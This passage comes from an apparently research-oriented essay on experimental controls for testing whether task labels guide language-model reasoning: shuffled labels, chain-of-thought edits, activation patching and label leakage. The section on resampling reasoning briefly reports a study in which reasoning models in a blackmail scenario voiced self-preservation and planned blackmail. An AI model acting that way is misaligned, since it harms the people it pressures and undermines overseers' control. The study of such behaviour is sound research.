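| Labels shuffled across all problems | Wording and frequency of the labels | Any mix of these names would help as much |
| Labels shuffled within a topic | Wording, frequency and broad topic | Only the topic helps, such as knowing that a problem is geometry |
| Labels drawn uniformly from the list | The list of names, but not their frequency | Any name from the list would help as much |
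| Meaningless strings, such as `qzv_41` | The label's position and rough length | The extra line or the extra tokens help |
| Coherent but irrelevant text | Length and fluency | Any readable text would help |

Drawing random labels uniformly is easy to program, but it makes rare labels as common as frequent ones. If the model then does better with its original labels, the change in label frequencies could be part of the reason.

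A program can give every trigonometry problem the same meaningless string or generate a new one for each problem. The difference matters when the prompt also contains labelled examples. If `qzv_41` labels both an example, sin 510°, and the new problem, sin 210°, the model can still use the shared label to group them. Using a different string for each problem removes this grouping information as well as the descriptive name.

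Irrelevant text, like the placebos for whole skills, can itself lower accuracy. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples of addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. It solved 46.4 percent of new problems with clean examples, 26.6 percent when each solution included about six true but irrelevant remarks, such as a list of the Earth's five oceans, and 6.0 percent when false arithmetic replaced the remarks. A solver may therefore do better with its labels than with irrelevant text only because the irrelevant text lowers its accuracy.

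Using several controls can separate effects that a single control would combine. Suppose a solver scores 80 percent with the original labels, 79 when a program shuffles them within topics, 76 with meaningless strings, and 73 when the program shuffles them across all problems. The solver scores 7 points higher with the original labels than with the full shuffle, but 3 of those points come from the harm that wrong labels do, since it scores 3 points lower with the full shuffle than with meaningless strings. The other 4 points are the benefit of the original labels over meaningless strings, and most of that benefit seems to come from the topic, because shuffling within topics lowers the score by only 1 point. An experimenter who ran only the full shuffle would probably credit the specific labels with all 7 points.

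### Labels that match by accident

A shuffled label is sometimes right. If label *i* belongs to a share pᵢ of the problems, then a problem with that label has a chance pᵢ of getting the same label back. The expected share of problems that keep their own label is therefore

M = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The table works this out for an invented set of problems in which one label is very common.

| Label | Share of problems (%) | Share that keep the label after a shuffle (%) |
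|---|---|---|
| `algebra` | 50 | 25.00 |
| `geometry` | 20 | 4.00 |
| `probability` | 15 | 2.25 |
| `number_theory` | 10 | 1.00 |
| `sequences` | 5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 100 | 32.50 |

Nearly a third of the "wrong" labels are right. Suppose the solver scores 80 percent with right labels and 68 percent with wrong ones, a true difference of 12 points. With shuffled labels it will score 0.325 × 80 + 0.675 × 68, or 71.9 percent, so the experimenter measures a difference of only 8.1 points. In general,

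measured effect = (1 − M) × true effect

and dividing 8.1 by 0.675 recovers the 12 points.

That correction assumes labels matter equally for every kind of problem. The experimenter would measure 6 points if the whole effect came from the algebra problems, half of which keep their label, but 10.2 if it all came from the other problems. A better method is to shuffle many times and average each problem's results over only the runs where its label changed. This gives every problem equal weight and recovers the 12 points in either case.

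Drawing uniformly from these five names would leave an average of 20 percent of the problems with their own label. For K labels the average is 1/K, and a shuffle can't average fewer matches than that, so short lists need the most care. With Didolkar and colleagues' 117 labels, a shuffle across all of MATH could leave fewer than 1 percent of problems matched, but a shuffle within probability, which had 11 labels, would leave at least 9 percent.

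Accidental matches are much more common when a prompt contains several random examples. In Didolkar and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the random condition put eight solved problems in the prompt. If a fifth of the library shares the new problem's label, the chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. If a twentieth shares it, the chance is 34 percent. So the random set often contained one or two matching examples, and the small measured gain of matched examples over random ones may understate the value of matching.

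### Labels that differ only in name

Counting exact matches misses labels that mean the same thing. GPT-4's printed list of 20 names for GSM8K includes four such pairs: `multiplication_and_addition` and `addition_and_multiplication`, `percentage_calculation` and `percentage_calculations`, `addition_and_subtraction` and `addition_subtraction`, and `multiplication_and_subtraction` and `subtraction_multiplication`. A program that swaps the names within one of these pairs will record a changed label, even though the advice is the same. The list also includes `basic_arithmetic`, which fits almost any GSM8K problem.

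Suppose the labeller in the invented example had split the algebra problems evenly between `algebra` and `algebraic_reasoning`, both of which are on the GSM8K list. The share of exact matches would fall from 32.5 to 20 percent, but another 12.5 percent of problems would receive the other name for the same thing. The effect would shrink just as much as before, but an experimenter who counted only exact matches would underestimate the problem.

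To prevent matches, the experimenter can merge synonymous labels before the shuffle, then have the program reshuffle whenever a problem gets its own label back. This isn't always possible. If 60 percent of the problems are algebra, only the other 40 percent can take an algebra label without a match, so at least 20 percent of all problems must keep their own label. Banning matches also makes the wrong labels less random. With only two labels, every problem gets the opposite one, and a solver that sees several labelled examples could learn to reverse them.

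Another remedy is to have someone who can't see the solver's answers grade each shuffled label as fitting, partly fitting or unrelated. For the ice cream problem, `combinations` would count as partly fitting, whereas a simple shuffle doesn't distinguish it from `triangle_geometry`. If the meaning of the label matters, accuracy should fall as the fit gets worse.

### Random answers and borrowed explanations

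Random labels first attracted wide attention in research on a different kind of label, the answer attached to an in-context example. A prompt might contain several film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and then a new one to classify. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct answers with random ones generally lowered performance by no more than 5 points. They concluded that the models used the examples mainly to pick up the range of possible answers, the kind of text and the format. When they used random English words as answers, models prompted in the ordinary way did another 5 to 16 points worse.

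Many of the random answers were correct by chance. With two possible answers, a uniform draw is right half the time. Min and colleagues found that the drop was even smaller when they drew answers according to their true frequencies. The calculation above predicts this, because common answers then match more often, but the more natural mix of answers may also have helped. When they made every answer wrong, the open model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

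Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages concealed large effects. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong answers. Across 17 datasets, in their own setup, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of answers they made wrong. They also proposed a ratio for comparing tasks:

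(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

The same ratio would work for task labels. If a solver scores 80 percent with the original labels, 77 with random ones and 70 with none, the ratio is 3/10, so 30 percent of the benefit depends on the labels fitting their problems. Random labels that happen to fit their problems lower the ratio. The ratio also means little when labels hardly help, because the denominator is then mostly ordinary variation between runs.

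Later studies reversed the answers instead of randomising them. Jerry Wei and colleagues found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) that small models ignored reversed answers, while large ones could override their prior knowledge and follow them. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) that reversal usually made performance significantly worse. Many of the random labels in the earlier control were correct by chance, so it was too mild to show how much a label's fit matters, and the early result does not show that models ignore it.

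In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2022) added explanations, which are more like task labels, to solved examples. As controls, they used scrambled explanations, true statements that explained nothing, and explanations taken from other examples. The correctly matched explanations helped large models more than the controls did, which suggests that the link between an explanation and its example mattered.

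### Random examples that beat relevant ones

In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) found the most instructive result for task labels, because their random control did better than related examples. They used a method in which a model writes and solves some related problems before it solves the given one. They kept most of the prompt unchanged but asked GPT-3.5 for different kinds of example, such as random mathematics problems or questions about biology. GPT-3.5 wrote five examples for each GSM8K problem and three for the other tasks. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column covers five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

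| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the problem | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "Not applicable" to the problem | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type of task | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, different type of task | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

In all three runs on GSM8K, each with a different sample of 500 problems, GPT-3.5 did better after writing about biology than after writing related mathematics problems. The difference on MATH was smaller and disappeared in one of the runs. On BIG-Bench Hard, relevant examples led biology by 1.5 points, and biology led random examples of a different type by 5.3 points. The choice of irrelevant control therefore mattered more there than relevance did, and an experimenter using only one of the two controls would have estimated the benefit of relevance as either 1.5 or 6.8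 points.

GPT-3.5 had followed the instructions. The relevant examples averaged 0.48 on a measure of similarity in meaning across the two mathematics collections, and the biology examples averaged 0.09. But related problems tend to be about as hard as the original. One MATH problem asks for the number of pairs of digits that satisfy an equation in base 7. As a relevant example, GPT-3.5 made up a problem asking for the base in which two three-digit numbers add up to 777, and to 888 if one of them is reversed. No such base exists, because reversing a three-digit number in base b changes it by a multiple of b² − 1, and the required change, b² + b + 1, is not a multiple of b² − 1 in any base that has a digit 8. The "not applicable" example for the same problem was simply to solve 2x + 5 = 10.

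Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each mathematical kind by hand. GPT-3.5 had correctly solved 62 percent of the relevant ones, 72 percent of the "not applicable" ones and 86 percent of the random ones. The researchers then moved the examples into a new prompt, where they could change the answers. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on MATH, in percent.

| Answers in the examples | Relevant | "Not applicable" | Random mathematics |
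|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 37.0 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| Written by GPT-4, mostly correct | 44.4 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Random numbers | 36.0 | 38.0 | 37.8 |

When GPT-4 supplied the answers to the examples, the relevant examples went from last place to first on MATH, 4.4 points ahead of the random ones. On GSM8K, the three kinds of examples were within half a point of one another. Qin and colleagues conclude that the key factor is the accuracy of the examples, not their relevance. Their evidence for accuracy is good, but the MATH results also suggest that relevance helps when the examples are accurate.

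Correct answers may not explain the whole improvement. Replacing all the answers to the relevant examples with random numbers lowered the score by only 1.0 point, while using GPT-4's answers raised it by 7.4. GPT-4 may also have contributed better explanations, and replacing the answers with random numbers could not test for that.

Qin and colleagues also tried fixed sets of examples that GPT-3.5 had written and people had checked. A mathematics set gave 75.7 percent on GSM8K and 36.8 percent on MATH, and a biology set gave 77.9 and 34.9 percent. These sets require less computation because the model writes them only once, and they did about as well as or better than the original method. But each set was used for every problem, so its examples couldn't be tailored to a particular one. The results show that correct general examples can work better than flawed relevant ones, but they don't show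 how well correct relevant examples would do.

A random control can differ from the original in quality as well as relevance. When a system uses labels to look up solved problems, a hard problem's label tends to fetch hard examples, while a shuffled label fetches examples of about average difficulty. If a model wrote the solutions, the easier ones will more often be right, which gives the shuffled condition an advantage that has nothing to do with labels. To prevent this, an experimenter can use only checked solutions and pair each relevant example with a random one of similar length and difficulty. Labels used without examples could have a milder version of the problem, since a labeller may write vaguer labels for problems it doesn't understand.

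### Newer models

Qin and colleagues got similar results on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, which scored 69.5 percent with relevant examples and 73.5 percent with biology examples.

In the original method, the model writes the examples and the answer in one response, so it may benefit from writing the examples as well as from having them. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Not the Example, but the Process*. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8 percent on GSM8K with no example, 57.9 percent when it wrote a related problem first, and 49.1 percent when it was given the same kind of example ready-made. On MATH, the scores were 33.3, 39.4 and 37.4 percent. Four other models also did best when they wrote the example themselves. If most of the benefit comes from the writing, it is less surprising that writing about biology also helped.

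However, these scores are suspiciously low, since the older GPT-4 solved 93 percent of GSM8K with ordinary fixed examples. Something in the prompts or the scoring seems to have lowered GPT-4.1's scores, and writing an example first may have helped mainly by avoiding that problem.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a scoring error in common test software for GSM8K, which took the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples to imitate, models often put the answer in a box, and the software misread it. Adding examples therefore seemed to improve reasoning when it was improving the format of the answers. After correcting the scoring, the researchers compared examples chosen at random with examples chosen by several methods, including similarity and complexity. For recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, hardly any method did better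 than giving no examples.

They also damaged the examples, either by shuffling all the words or by replacing half or all of them with "XXX". In most settings this made little difference to the Qwen2.5 models, especially the largest. Older models such as Llama 2 7B did benefit from intact examples. This makes a tie between relevant and random examples hard to interpret in a newer model, because the labels may have sorted the library badly or the solver may not have used the examples. Adding a condition with damaged examples can help distinguish these two explanations.

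Jiang and colleagues tested skill libraries with two agents from 2026, one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other GPT-5.4. As the library grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of opened skills that were right fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, while the agents' success rate rose from 36.4 to 39.3 percent.

Besides the similar and dissimilar wrong skills, the experiment included wrong skills drawn at random. If success rose or fell steadily with how wrong the skills were, the success rate among random ones should have been between the other two. But with 5 skills, agents succeeded 31.8 percent of the time among random ones, less often than among either similar or dissimilar ones. With 100 skills, they succeeded most often among random ones, at 41.9 percent, compared with 39.6 percent among similar ones and 36.4 percent among dissimilar ones.

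The agents usually still opened the right skill, so this result doesn't show that the skill is unnecessary. With 100 skills in the library, the Gemini agent opened the right one in about 65 percent of its runs, yet only 0.7 percent of what it opened was right. This could happen if it opened nearly everything. An agent that opens all 100 skills is right 1 percent of the time, and if it does so in 65 percent of runs and opens nothing in the rest, which count as zero, the average is 0.65 percent. The GPT-5.4 agent was more selective, but it also opened the right skill in most runs. The experiment therefore shows that these agents can tolerate a lot of irrelevant material alongside the right skill. To test whether they need the right skill, a shuffled control would have to remove it.

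## When the label changes but the model keeps the right category

After an experimenter deletes or changes a label, the solver can still read the problem. Suppose the experimenter changes the label above the ice cream problem from `combinations_with_repetition` to `combinations`. A capable solver may still work out the right category from the problem's wording, which allows repeated flavours. It then answers 35, as it did with the right label, and the experiment shows no effect.

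This null result could mean that the solver never uses labels, or that it can take the category from either the label or the problem. In the second case, either source is enough by itself, so removing only one changes nothing, even though the solver can use both.

The category can reappear in the text if the solver writes it out or uses the right method. It can also be present in the model's internal activity without appearing in the text. Detecting the two cases requires different kinds of experiments.

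### Resampling the reasoning

Macar and colleagues developed a way to check whether deleted content returns. They cut a chain of thought just before a chosen sentence and have the model write the rest again 100 times. Because the new text may make the same point a few sentences later, they look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it is close enough, they cut just before it and resample again. The content's *resilience* is the number of rounds for which it keeps returning.

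The researchers tested this on four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario, with 20 chains of thought from each. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of deletion, while sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove. When the researchers counted only continuations where the deleted content never returned, removing a planning sentence clearly affected the outcome, but removing a self-preservation statement had almost no effect. Deleting each sentence just once had made all kinds of sentence look about equally important.

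A task label at the start of a solution has a similar role to a planning sentence, so deleting it once could also understate its importance. But the continuations in which its content never returns are a selected group. On the ice cream problem, the solver may have misread the question in those runs, which could explain both the missing category and the wrong answer.

Handwritten replacement sentences changed the blackmail rate far less than sentences the model wrote itself. The difference was much smaller in the text immediately after the inserted sentence, where the model changed its plan after 64.7 percent of handwritten sentences and 67.4 percent of its own. This suggests that the model often changed its plan briefly after a handwritten sentence, then returned to its earlier plan.

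On MATH problems, the model carried on as if nothing had happened after 9.2 percent of the handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3 percent of its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. A handwritten label swap might therefore exaggerate the effect of a label on mathematics problems, so we can't assume that it always understates the effect.

An experimenter can test this by inserting `combinations` by hand in one condition and, in another, sampling the solver's labels until it writes `combinations` itself. A strong solver may almost never do so, in which case the handwritten swap tests a mistake that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

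### How well models recover from altered reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured how often models recover from changes to their chain of thought. They used nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had solved. They cut each chain of thought at five points, between 10 and 90 percent of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. The same model then continued the altered chain eight times, and counted as recovered if at least five answers were right.

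Some of the edits were misleading, such as a false mathematical fact, a wrong next step, or the opening of a chain of thought about something else. Others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases recovery was nearly perfect, and results were similar on science and logic problems. Edits near the beginning did more damage, and the smallest model recovered least often. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning.

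In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model was looking for a two-digit number when the researchers inserted a sentence about bias in machine learning. The model continued with an example about facial recognition, then identified the digression and returned to finding the number.

Expressing doubt seems to help the model recover. In unaltered reasoning, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose immediately after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning instead reduced the share to 6.8 percent in the rewritten part and 7.6 percent in the model's continuation. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though the meaning stayed the same. An experimenter who rewrites the sentences around a label to make the swap look natural may therefore change the answer through style alone.

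Recovery also made the reasoning longer. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the chain of thought by 9 to 32 percent, and a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by at least 53 percent. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote several times as much after every kind of edit, even a correct step from another model, so its extra length can't be attributed to recovery from errors. A label experiment should also record length. If accuracy is unchanged but the solver writes more without the label, the label may have reduced the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

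These results probably overstate how well a solver would recover from a wrong label. Every model had already solved every problem, and all the edits except paraphrasing changed only the latest step, leaving any earlier correct steps in place. Irrelevant text is also easier to notice than a plausible wrong category. Wang and Zhang's models, which were trained to follow preplans, did much worse when given one from another problem. Von Recum and colleagues scored only the final answers, so we don't know how often the models restated what the edit had removed.

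### Counting how often the right category returns

An experimenter can test a label the same way. Suppose a solver labels the ice cream problem correctly, and the experimenter changes the label to `combinations`, deletes everything after it, and samples 100 continuations. The results might look like this invented example.

| What the solver does after the swap | Runs | Answers of 35 |
|---|---|---|
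| Allows repeated flavours | 70 | 66 |
| Counts only different flavours | 25 | 0 |
| Uses some other method | 5 | 1 |

The solver gets 67 runs right, and in 66 of them it returned to the right category. A stronger solver might return to it in 98 runs, and the swap would then have almost no effect on accuracy. That would be good evidence that the solver doesn't need the label, but not that it ignores the label when the label is right.

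The experimenter should compare this count with the count from unedited runs, since a solver with the right label may also restate the category later. The experimenter should also compare it with the count from runs where the label is deleted but not replaced. If the right category appears in 95 runs after deletion but only 70 after the swap, the wrong label is preventing some of the recovery.

Searching for the category's name would miss many cases, because a solver can choose 3 from 7, which gives 35, without writing "combinations with repetition". Automatic similarity measures could count the wrong label as a match for the right one, because the two share most of their words. It would be better for someone who can't see the final answers to classify the method in each run.

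Text written under the old label can also keep the old category in the prompt. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, found this problem when they compared an agent's history with and without a plan it had written, keeping the actions and observations the same. They measured how much the model's internal states differed in direction, with zero meaning no difference. For Llama 3.1 70B on 80 simulated household tasks, the difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan but only 0.110 at the second.

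By the second action, however, the history "without" the plan included a thought and an action that the agent had produced with the plan in its context. Some of the apparent fading could come from this leftover text. In a reasoning model, the researchers tried removing the written reasoning from that history only, but the two histories then differed even before the plan appeared. For a label, the simplest solution is to discard everything the solver wrote after it. If the later text has to stay, the experimenter should make the same cuts in both conditions.

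### Copying internal values between runs

Even if the right category never returns in the text, it may be present in the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token in each of its layers. Activation patching tests what these numbers do by copying some of them from one run into another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a problem it solves, and save the activations.
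2. Change the problem so that the model no longer gives that answer.
3. Run the changed problem again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the original answer comes back.

If copying activations from one run into another changes the answer, those activations carried information that affects it. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show which information mattered, because a patch copies everything stored at that place. For example, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) looks for an internal plan of operations by copying activations at every token of one word problem into a matched problem. This could transfer other details of the problem along with the plan.

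An earlier study, *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024), shows how to stop the model from solving the problem again after a patch. Tao, Chen and Liu gave models the same kind of task in two runs. The solved examples used the answers "true" and "false" in the first run, and "cat" and "dog", respectively, in the second. They then copied the activations at the last token from the first run into the second. If the model was about to answer "true" in the first run and "dog" in the second, the patch could make it answer "cat" in the second. The model had taken the answer from the first run and expressed it in the words of the second.

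In Gemma 7B this worked best around layers 18 to 20. The two runs contained different test questions, so the model couldn't have reached the copied answer by solving the question in the second run. The words in this experiment were answers rather than task labels, but a category could work the same way. Renaming `combinations` to `group_17` might change the text but not the internal category.

### Evidence for internal categories

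The categories a model uses internally may not match the ones it writes. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, looked for the main patterns of variation in models' activations across 50,000 mathematics solutions. They treated each end of a pattern as a skill and had GPT-5 describe some of these skills afterwards. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest pattern ran from symbolic calculus at one end to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects, such as graphs, at the other. In Qwen2.5 3B, it ran from symbolic calculus to proofs about strategies in combinatorial games.

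That part of the study is correlational, because it describes which solutions produce similar activations. The researchers also used the patterns to choose training data, which improved accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 20 percent and did better than choosing by human-defined skills. Adding a pattern to the activations while the model was working raised the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts by up to 4.8 percent. These are causal effects on performance, but they don't show that a model assigns a problem to one of these skills and then solves it accordingly. The main implication for label experiments is that swapping one human-sounding category for another may not correspond to any distinction the model makes.

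More direct evidence comes from experiments that change one concept inside a model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, which finds a pattern of activity for each word that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active before it answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". This shows that the pattern affected what the model reported, but not that a problem category affects how it reasons.

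They also showed how to stop the model from re-deriving a concept internally. They split the model's representation of each concept into a small part that the lens could read and a large remainder. Swapping the small part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. To test whether later layers were rebuilding the readable part from the remainder, the researchers repeated the remainder swap while holding the readable values at their original level in every layer and at every position, and the 5 percent fell to zero. A label experiment could hold the internal category fixed in the same way, so that the solver can't rebuild it from the problem.

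Another of their experiments suggests that a model can use a category without its name being active. They gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the lens never showed "adjective". When they asked which part of speech came next, the lens showed the word at three positions in the same passage. Asking a solver for a task label may likewise activate a name that would otherwise be absent. Finding no internal name also doesn't prove that the solver isn't using the category.

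Many task labels contain several words, which the original lens handles poorly. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) extended it to phrases in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. In one prompt, a model has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it presumably has to identify a black hole first. The researchers replaced such intermediate concepts in five models and checked whether the answer shifted towards the one that fit the new concept.

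Swapping the old concept for a new one moved the new answer into the ten most likely and the old answer out of them in 16 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the model and the version of the lens. Random changes of the same size did this in less than 2 percent. This is causal evidence that an intermediate concept the model doesn't write down can affect its answer. Only deleting the old concept often suppressed the old answer but rarely produced the new one.

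Gong and colleagues also give an example very close to a task label. Qwen3 14B answered 6 to two similar counting problems, but the internal reading was associated with combinations for one problem and permutations for the other. This evidence is only correlational, because they didn't swap the two concepts and check whether the method changed.

In a simpler task, both correlations and interventions link a model's activity for a category word to what it writes next. *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) reports tests in which small models listed as many animals as they could. The models tended to name several related animals before moving to another group. Activity for a word such as "water" rose before a model moved to water animals. The researchers then added the activity pattern for a category word while the model was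 listing animals from another group. In Gemma 2 9B, the next animal belonged to the new category up to 45 percent of the time.

The second result shows that activity for a category word can cause a switch. It doesn't show how much the natural rise in activity contributes to ordinary switches, because the added activity may be much stronger. Choosing the next animal is also a much simpler task than choosing a method for a mathematics problem.

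### Changing the label and the internal category together

If either the label or the problem's text is enough to give the solver the right category, an experiment has to interfere with both. For the ice cream problem, the experimenter could change the written label to `combinations`, replace the internal category with `combinations` wherever the solver processes the problem's text, or do both. The experimenter would leave the activations at the label unchanged, so that the label can still provide the category. The table shows invented percentages of runs that end in 35.

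| Written label | Internal category unchanged | Internal category replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 95 | 90 |
| Wrong | 92 | 30 |

Changing only the label lowers the score by 3 points and changing only the internal category lowers it by 5, but changing both lowers it by 65. The label therefore makes a difference of 60 points when the solver can't get the category from the problem (right-hand column). If the solver never used the label, both figures in that column would be about the same. An experimenter who ran only the label swap would miss this effect and conclude that the label hardly matters.

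A further condition could also replace the category at the label's position. If accuracy then falls to about 30 percent even with the right label, the label probably works by activating the internal category. If accuracy stays high, the solver is using the label in some other way, or the patch has missed part of the category.

The experimenter could copy activations from a problem that asks for three different flavours, but that would also copy the condition that flavours can't be repeated. Swapping only the concept, as Gong and colleagues did, would be more precise. A random patch of the same size would show how much accuracy falls from disturbance alone. If swapping the concept made the answer 10 more common, that would show that the new category was steering the solution. The experimenter would also need to check the text after the patch, because the solver could still write the right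 category later and recover.

Even a clear result would show only that the label can guide the solver when the other source is blocked. It would not show how much the solver relies on the label when both sources are available.

No published study appears to have run this combined test on task labels. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest, and it changed written reasoning and activations in separate experiments. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to move through a small grid, collect a key and reach a goal. When the researchers gave it part of the reasoning from another decision, its next move tended to follow that reasoning. Editing its activations had much less effect, even though information about the state of the grid could be read from them. Being able to read a category from a solver's activations therefore does not show that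 the solver uses it, or that editing those activations will change the answer.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which move the model favoured. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. A solver might settle on a method well before it writes the category down. If so, changing the written label would be too late to affect the method, and the experimenter would need to intervene earlier.

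## Labels that contain part of the answer

A label can raise accuracy simply because it contains information about the answer or how to derive it, a problem called leakage. If an experimenter removes or swaps such a label, many answers will change. This will look like good evidence that categories guide reasoning, even if the solver only used work that the labeller had already done.

For example, one problem asks for the remainder of 3¹⁰⁰ on division by 1001. The trick is to notice that 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13. When powers of 3 are divided by 7, 11 or 13, the remainders soon start to repeat, so it is easy to find that those of 3¹⁰⁰ are 4, 1 and 3. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one number from 0 to 1000 has those three remainders, and it is 991.

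| Label | What the solver gets from it |
|---|---|
| `number_theory` | The topic, which is already obvious from the word "remainder" |
| `modular_exponentiation` | The type of problem |
| `chinese_remainder_theorem` | A tool, and a hint that 1001 can be split up |
| `split_1001_into_7_11_13` | The decisive trick, already applied to this problem |
| `remainders_4_1_3_for_7_11_13` | The intermediate results |
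| `remainder_991` | The answer |

A solver that reads only `remainders_4_1_3_for_7_11_13` can work out 991 without ever seeing the problem.

The difference between a useful category and a leak is a matter of degree. A label is more likely to be a useful category if it would fit many problems with different answers and the labeller could write it without starting on the solution. `chinese_remainder_theorem` does well on both criteria. `split_1001_into_7_11_13` fits other problems about 1001, but the labeller had to factor 1001 to write it. On a hard problem, however, finding the right theorem may be most of the work, in which case even the theorem's name gives away much of the solution.

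An ordinary category label can also reveal the answer. Suppose the question is whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The label `finding_a_counterexample` fits thousands of problems, but a solver can infer from it that the answer is no.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to full written skills. The benchmark has 87 professional tasks, which agents attempt with and without skills written by people. Each skill must offer expertise for a class of problems without giving the solution to any one of them. An automated check rejects skills that contain a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs, or commands copied from its reference solution.

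A skill can follow these rules and still supply the decisive step. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they passed 1.9 percent of the time. With a skill that named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard method, and gave the function calls for it, they passed 68.5 percent of the time. A hydrologist would know this method, so it counts as expertise, but naming it also removed most of the difficulty.

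### How the answer gets in

Showing the labeller the answer is the most direct way for part of it to end up in the label. A labeller that has read a worked solution can name the method that succeeded, which may not be the one the problem suggests. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* gives the model that writes a card the problem, the reference answer, the full attempt at a solution, and whether that attempt was right. This is reasonable as long as solvers use the card only for other problems.

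A labeller much stronger than the solver can put part of the answer in a label without being shown the answer, because it can work it out. If a weak solver improves with a strong model's labels, the improvement may come from the strong model's ability to solve the problem rather than from categorisation.

A fixed list of labels limits how much of the answer a label can reveal, while free-form labels have no such limit. Choosing one of 117 labels conveys at most about 7 bits, equivalent to the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, and identifying a whole number from 0 to 1000 takes about 10. A fixed list gives little protection on true-or-false questions, because one bit is enough to give the answer.

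The third route is a library that contains the test problem itself. *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested this with published skill cards of the same kind. With retrieved cards, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 10.4 points, GPT-5.4's by 4.2 and GPT-5.5's by 0.6. But some cards came from the test problems, so a solver could receive a summary of the solution to the problem it was working on. When the researchers removed those cards, the gains did not persist, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.6 points lower than it did with no card.

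The results of *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* fit this pattern. Its main mathematics test kept source and test problems apart, and GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.8 points. In another test, the researchers made cards from 7,616 contest problems and tried them on 120 questions from recent competitions. Average changes for the five models ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.9.

The cards seem to have helped mostly with problems that were already in the library, since even the weaker solvers' gains did not persist without the source cards. The ICML researchers' conclusion that cards are useful scaffolding for weaker solvers therefore seems too generous.

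The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 random cards and cards that the search had ranked lower. Among the problems whose answers changed, a larger share then went from right to wrong. Examining failures by hand, the researchers traced many to cards that only partly applied. These cards introduced caveats, changed conventions, pointed to the wrong limiting case, or led to drift in the symbols. A wrong limiting case might mean using a rule for very large values of a variable when the problem concerns very small ones.

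GPT-5.5's fall from 0.6 points above direct solving to 2.6 points below may have two causes. If the search returns the next-best card once the source card is gone, the solver loses a summary of the solution and also gains a card that may mislead it. Testing those problems with no card at all would separate the two effects.

### Searching the label for signs of a solution

Wang and Zhang built a simple detector for their preplans, the short analyses that come before a plan. They wanted the model that wrote the training examples to describe a problem without starting to solve it. Their prompt banned derivations, computed values and formulas longer than 15 characters. A program then gave each preplan a "spoiler score" from 0 to 6, with one point for each of these signs:

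| Sign | Condition |
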